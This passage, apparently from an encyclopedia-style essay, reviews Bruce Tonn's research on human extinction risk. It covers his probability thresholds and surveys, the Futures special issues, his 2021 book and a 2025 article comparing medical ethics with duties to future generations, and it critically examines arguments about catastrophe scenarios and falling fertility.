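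Tonn and Stiefel judged the methods by criteria including how much work they take, whether outsiders can follow them and whether policymakers would believe the results. They recommended combining several. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a later study of the same problem, endorses most of their recommendations. Still, no combination could distinguish a risk of 10^-20 from one of 10^-15, because humanity has never died out and experts have no experience with probabilities that small.

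Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, then asked what society should do with such estimates. They described the risk over 1,000 years by a lower and an upper probability. With invented numbers, for example, the evidence might support a risk of at least 1% without ruling out 20%. They also defined six levels of action, from doing nothing at Level I to an "extreme war footing" at Level VI, with whole economies organised around reducing the risk. The right level depends on the range of probabilities and on one of three philosophical perspectives. Two of these, fairness and maintaining options, resemble the 2009 criteria. The third, "no regrets", replaces unfinished business.

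This is more useful than a single limit because the response can grow with the danger. The tone also changed. In 2009 Tonn had written that humanity met the standard by chance, but the 2014 paper starts from the view, attributed to many people, that the risk is "high and intolerable".

### Why people do not plan that far ahead

In the Halifax lecture, Tonn described psychological and political barriers to very long-term planning. According to Spacing, Tonn said that people rarely think more than 15 years ahead and doubt that societies can control their future. Tonn also said that politicians are too busy managing staff and basic duties to think much about the laws they pass, and that heavy public debt limits what governments can attempt. Tonn saw planners as well placed to mediate between an uncertain public and inactive governments.

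Tonn had some evidence for the short horizon from a web survey of almost 600 people, which he described in 2007. Respondents said how many years ahead they thought of when someone told them to be more concerned about "the future". The average was 14 years and the median was 10. Most respondents were well educated and employed, so Tonn had expected them to look further ahead.

But in *Beliefs about human extinction*, Tonn (2009) reported that 45% of almost 600 respondents to a web survey, apparently the same one, believed that humans would become extinct. Many of them thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years. Evidently people can expect extinction without including it in the future they worry about.

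Tonn concluded that people care about the future mainly when they expect to be in it, and suggested that they might need to live for at least 150 to 200 years to take the very long term seriously. One survey question is weak evidence for this. Parents already save for grandchildren whose old age they will never see, and longer lives could also keep short-sighted leaders in power longer.

Tonn and Tonn later gave a more modest account of the problem. They wrote that the distant future is too abstract to imagine, that thinking about extinction makes people anxious, and that people fear having to give up income and comfort for strangers they can never know.

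## What has Tonn done as an editor and in later writing?

Tonn's best-documented editorial work was for *Futures*, the peer-reviewed journal that published most of Tonn's papers on extinction. Tonn edited two special issues, one with Donald MacGregor in 2009 and one with Seth Baum in 2015. Some accounts give Tonn's regular title at the journal as consulting editor, others as associate editor. The author notes for Tonn's 2021 book and 2025 article mention neither, so the title and its dates remain uncertain.

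### The 2009 special issue

In *Are we doomed?*, Tonn and MacGregor (2009) introduced a journal issue on human extinction, with papers on dangers such as nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroid impacts. The issue's overall conclusion was that killing the last humans would be difficult, but that an unlikely combination of disasters might do it.

Human extinction is hard to describe partly because there are so many people. If a disaster killed 99.99% of 8 billion people, 800,000 would survive, probably scattered over several continents. Anyone describing extinction has to explain what happens to these survivors, and several contributors tried to do so by writing scenarios.

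In *The seventh mass extinction*, Carpenter and Bishop (2009) described a human extinction that takes only about 70 years, starting in 2010. Global warming brings famine, floods and wars over resources. Lethal engineered organisms follow, amid growing terrorism, and then an impact sets off earthquakes, tsunamis and finally glaciation. In *Tomorrow will die*, Goux-Baudiment (2009) used only known dangers and a span of 150 years, which she conceded might seem too short. In *Human extinction scenario frameworks*, Lopes and colleagues (2009) discussed how to write such scenarios, hoping that people would learn to change before a catastrophe.

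The faster scenarios depend heavily on disasters happening close together. Impacts large enough to threaten humanity are very rare, but Carpenter and Bishop assume that one occurs within decades of the worst wars and epidemics in history.

### A thousand-year scenario

Tonn and MacGregor (2009), in *A singular chain of events*, allowed much more time. Their scenario has three blocks of events:

1. Disasters kill a large share of humanity within a few years.
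2. Civilisation and technology regress, and the population falls further.
3. The survivors face global environmental changes that they are not prepared to handle.

The last person suffocates by the year 3000.

Each block removes a defence against the next. To use invented numbers, the first might reduce the population from 8 billion to 100 million, and the second might leave a million farmers and hunters without power stations, vaccines or satellites. A change in the climate or the air might then kill them all, though a modern society could survive it with filters and heated greenhouses. This is more believable than a single disaster that kills everyone, because no one event has to reach the whole population.

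The second block is the weakest. The survivors would have centuries to rebuild, and the scenario works only if they fail everywhere. Even if they did fail, humans lived with simple technology for almost all of their 300,000 years and survived ice ages. The environmental changes in the third block would have to be worse than the ice ages, or the survivors much less capable than their ancestors. A poisonous gas is also a more plausible cause of the suffocation than a lack of oxygen, because the atmosphere holds so much oxygen that a thousand years without any plants would barely reduce it.

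A detailed chain is also less likely than any of its links. Suppose the first block has a 10% chance of happening, the survivors then have a 20% chance of never recovering, and the third block has a 5% chance of killing them. The chance of the whole chain is 0.1%. Many other chains are possible, though, so the total risk could be higher. Even 0.1% is far more than the 10^-20 that Tonn considered acceptable.

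The federal record of *A Singular Chain of Events* lists Oak Ridge as the research organisation and the Energy Department's efficiency office as the sponsor, so Tonn probably still had a post at the laboratory in 2009, or had one while writing the paper.

### Who expects extinction?

The 2009 issue also included the web survey in which 45% of respondents expected humans to become extinct. Some of them thought extinction was at least 5,000 years away.

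Tonn used logistic regression to see who held this belief. The method estimates how each characteristic relates to the odds of a "yes" while holding the others constant. Secular respondents were more likely than Protestants to expect extinction. Older people and those who thought humans had little control over their future were also more likely to expect it, as were people who thought about the future more and found it easier to imagine.

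The last result is awkward for Tonn, who wants people to think further ahead. If doing so convinces them that extinction is coming and that they can't prevent it, they may do less about it. But the survey cannot show whether thinking about the future causes pessimism or pessimists think about the future more.

The survey also cannot show what share of any country's population expects extinction, because its respondents were not a random sample. They answered on the web, and most were well-educated and employed. The margin of error of about 4 percentage points that would apply to a result of 45% in a random sample of 600 therefore does not apply here. The question also had no deadline, so someone thinking of the death of the sun could answer "yes" without being worried.

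### The 2015 special issue

By 2015 the editors wanted to move on to practical measures. In their *Introduction*, Baum and Tonn (2015) wrote that earlier work had dealt mostly with the moral importance of catastrophes, their probability, and the nature of each threat, and much less with how to confront the threats as a group. They invited papers from any discipline and did not try to balance the topics. The issue contains ten papers besides the introduction, and Baum wrote or co-wrote three of them. On the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's page *Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum, who directs the institute, also contrasts the issue's practical focus with the 2009 collection.

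The first paper reports a better survey than Tonn's. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley questioned people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and asked about a fixed period. They found that 39% put the probability of humans being "wiped out in the next 100 years" at 30% or more. That suggests real concern, although many people choose a number like 30% when they have little idea. The survey also found that 78% agreed that "we need to transform our worldview and way of life", but this is easy to say in a survey because it doesn't commit anyone to anything.

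Two papers on refuges are relevant to how hard it would be to kill the last humans. Nick Beckstead argued that refuges would help only in a narrow range of disasters, because in milder ones enough people would survive anyway, and in worse ones the people in the refuge would die too. Isolated communities and some refuges also already exist. Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra designed underground, underwater and space refuges that need nothing from the Earth's surface. They did not estimate whether these would be worth the money, so they did not answer Beckstead's main objection.

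Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce instead asked how to feed everyone if crops failed. They proposed growing mushrooms on trees and edible bacteria on natural gas, and calculated that this could keep all of humanity alive for at least five years. If they are right, these foods could prevent many of the deaths in the first block of Tonn and MacGregor's scenario. But people would have to expand production very quickly during the catastrophe, when transport and trade might also be failing.

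Three papers dealt with computing. Andy Majot and Roman Yampolskiy warned that governments with quantum computers could break current encryption and spy on whole populations. Miles Brundage reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and agreed that advanced AI was a major threat, but found little in it about which technologies to speed up or slow down. Milan Ćirković linked the risk from AI to the question of whether humans live in a computer simulation.

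Baum's closing paper differs most from Tonn's own approach. Baum argued that people can probably reduce most of the total threat through actions that also bring benefits soon or fit into things they already do. This case is easier to make than Tonn's, because voters do not have to care about the year 3000. The argument works less well for projects whose benefits are all far in the future. Haqq-Misra's paper in the same issue discussed one such project, a plan to enlarge the polar ice caps over thousands of years to stabilise the climate.

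### Converging technologies

Tonn has also written about technologies that could transform society. In a chapter for Bainbridge and Roco's *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (2006), Tonn imagined households that generate their own electricity, recycle their water, grow much of their food and make materials with small machines.

This would upset standard economics. If a family starts producing at home the $3,000 worth of power and vegetables it used to buy each year, it lives as well as before, but gross national product and taxable sales both fall by $3,000. Tonn asked how governments would then measure unemployment or pay for pensions, and urged social scientists to work on such questions before the changes happened.

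Tonn wrote the chapter to provoke thought rather than to forecast the future, but some of it has proved accurate. AI systems now translate languages and compose messages for their users, as he expected. Most homes still depend on the electricity grid, however, and none has a machine that assembles goods atom by atom.

Tonn edited the 2013 volume with Roco and colleagues, led its chapter on Earth-scale systems such as the climate, energy and farming, and co-wrote another on sustainability. The study drew on five workshops on several continents and recommended a US federal office to coordinate work across the sciences. Its summary compares the importance of such "convergence" to that of engines in the industrial revolution. Tonn's chapter was more cautious, describing difficult trade-offs as far more likely than technical solutions without serious political, social or economic drawbacks.

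### The 2021 book

Tonn's *Anticipation, Sustainability, Futures and Human Extinction* combines most of these subjects. It begins with existential risks and the reasons to care about future generations, then turns to duties, policy tools and institutions. Tonn lists twelve "perpetual obligations", which every generation has. The book also covers organisations that could last long enough to help meet them, a subject that goes back to Tonn's work on the Court of Generations.

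Tonn argues that societies should look ahead by millennia as well as decades, and should assess all existential risks together. The second point follows from the 2009 scenario. Suppose a worldwide harvest failure and a severe pandemic each have a 10% chance of happening in a century. The chance of both would be 1% if they were unrelated, but 3% if hunger made a pandemic three times as likely. A health agency and a farming agency that each studied only its own danger would miss this increase.

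Joint assessment is a sensible goal, but it is hard to do well. Ten risks form 45 pairs, and researchers have little data on how the risks in most pairs interact. Specialists still have to do much of the work, since vaccines and flood defences require different skills. Joint assessment is probably most useful for finding weaknesses that many disasters would expose, such as small food reserves.

Tonn also wants deep cultural change, and a late chapter of the book is titled "Passing Through a Socio-Cultural Singularity". In the 2006 chapter, Tonn quoted a definition of the "singularity" as a point at which technology speeds up human development so much that nobody can reliably picture what comes after. A year later, in the paper on futures sustainability, Tonn wrote that civilisation would have to pass through the "mythic 'singularity'" to become sustainable. The book's chapter title places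 the break in society and culture. Tonn may be right that small reforms will not make people plan for millennia, but it is hard to plan for a change that nobody can picture beforehand.

### Doctors and descendants

In August 2025, Tonn addressed the argument to doctors in an article written with Christopher Tonn, an ear, nose and throat specialist in the US Air Force. They compare the medical principle "do no harm" with the duty not to harm future generations, for whom extinction would be the ultimate harm. Doctors protect life one patient at a time, which makes an abstract duty easier to understand. They also ask ageing patients to give things up for their health, much as a society might have to make sacrifices for its descendants.

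Tonn and Tonn propose that medical schools consider covering extinction in ethics courses, and that training for futurists use the medical comparison. They also want both professions to talk about children and grandchildren instead of "humanity". This should make the subject less remote, but the effect weakens for later generations. A person living ten generations (about 300 years) from now could have 1,024 ancestors in today's generation, so any one of us would account for only a small share of that person's ancestry.

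The comparison has a more basic weakness. A doctor's duty is to a particular patient, who can describe the problem and refuse the treatment. Future people can do neither, and nobody knows who they will be. Someone could therefore be an excellent doctor and still think we owe nothing to people in the year 3000. The comparison works better as an explanation of Tonn's view than as an argument for it.

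In the AMA Journal of Ethics' *Author Interview*, Tonn suggested that health workers might raise these ideas with patients to build support for "broader, top-down planning" against extinction. That goes further than the article, which says that doctors should raise the ideas respectfully and at appropriate times, and that the proposals need much more thought. Patients come for help with their own health and may find it hard to object when a doctor raises a political cause.

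Tonn also described a question that the published article left out: if humanity were about to die out, how could palliative care, which relieves the suffering of seriously ill people, help everyone face it? This may be the project's most original idea, because it gives medicine a task that other professions could not easily do.

### Would low fertility end humanity?

Tonn and Tonn's main example of a shared concern is falling fertility. They say humans are sure to go extinct if the worldwide rate drops below replacement and "never rebounds". For this they cite *Demographic collapse*, a paper from Tonn's first special issue in which Bainbridge (2009) warned that Europe's low birth rates could spread to the rest of the world.

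The claim is arithmetically correct. At a rate of 1.4, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the last, because 1.4 divided by 2.1 is about 0.67. The table shows how long the decline would take from 8 billion people, assuming 30 years per generation and no change in death rates. The two lower rates are the ones Tonn and Tonn give for Japan and South Korea.

| Worldwide fertility rate | Size of each generation compared with the last | Years until 8 million people are left | Years until two people are left |
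|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 95% | about 4,200 | about 13,600 |
| 1.4 (Japan) | 67% | about 510 | about 1,640 |
| 1.1 (South Korea) | 52% | about 320 | about 1,030 |

The conclusion depends entirely on the word "never". Even at South Korea's rate, people would have to keep having too few children for a thousand years, through enormous changes in housing, work and religion. Fertility also differs between groups. If 99% of people had 1.4 children per woman and 1% had 3, and children followed their parents' example, the two groups would be about the same size after six generations. The total population would stop falling at roughly 1.4 billion and then grow. This recovery is not certain, because many children of large families choose smaller ones, but it shows why today's rates cannot simply be extended forever.

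Tonn and Tonn distinguish people who do not want children from those who want them but cannot have them, perhaps because of age or exposure to toxic chemicals. Egg freezing and in vitro fertilisation can help some of the second group but not the first, whom governments have found very hard to influence.

Bainbridge found both moderate and radical social responses unsatisfactory, and suggested that the species might survive only by evolving into something no longer human. Tonn could hardly accept this, because one of the obligations in his 2021 book is to protect what is essential to being human.
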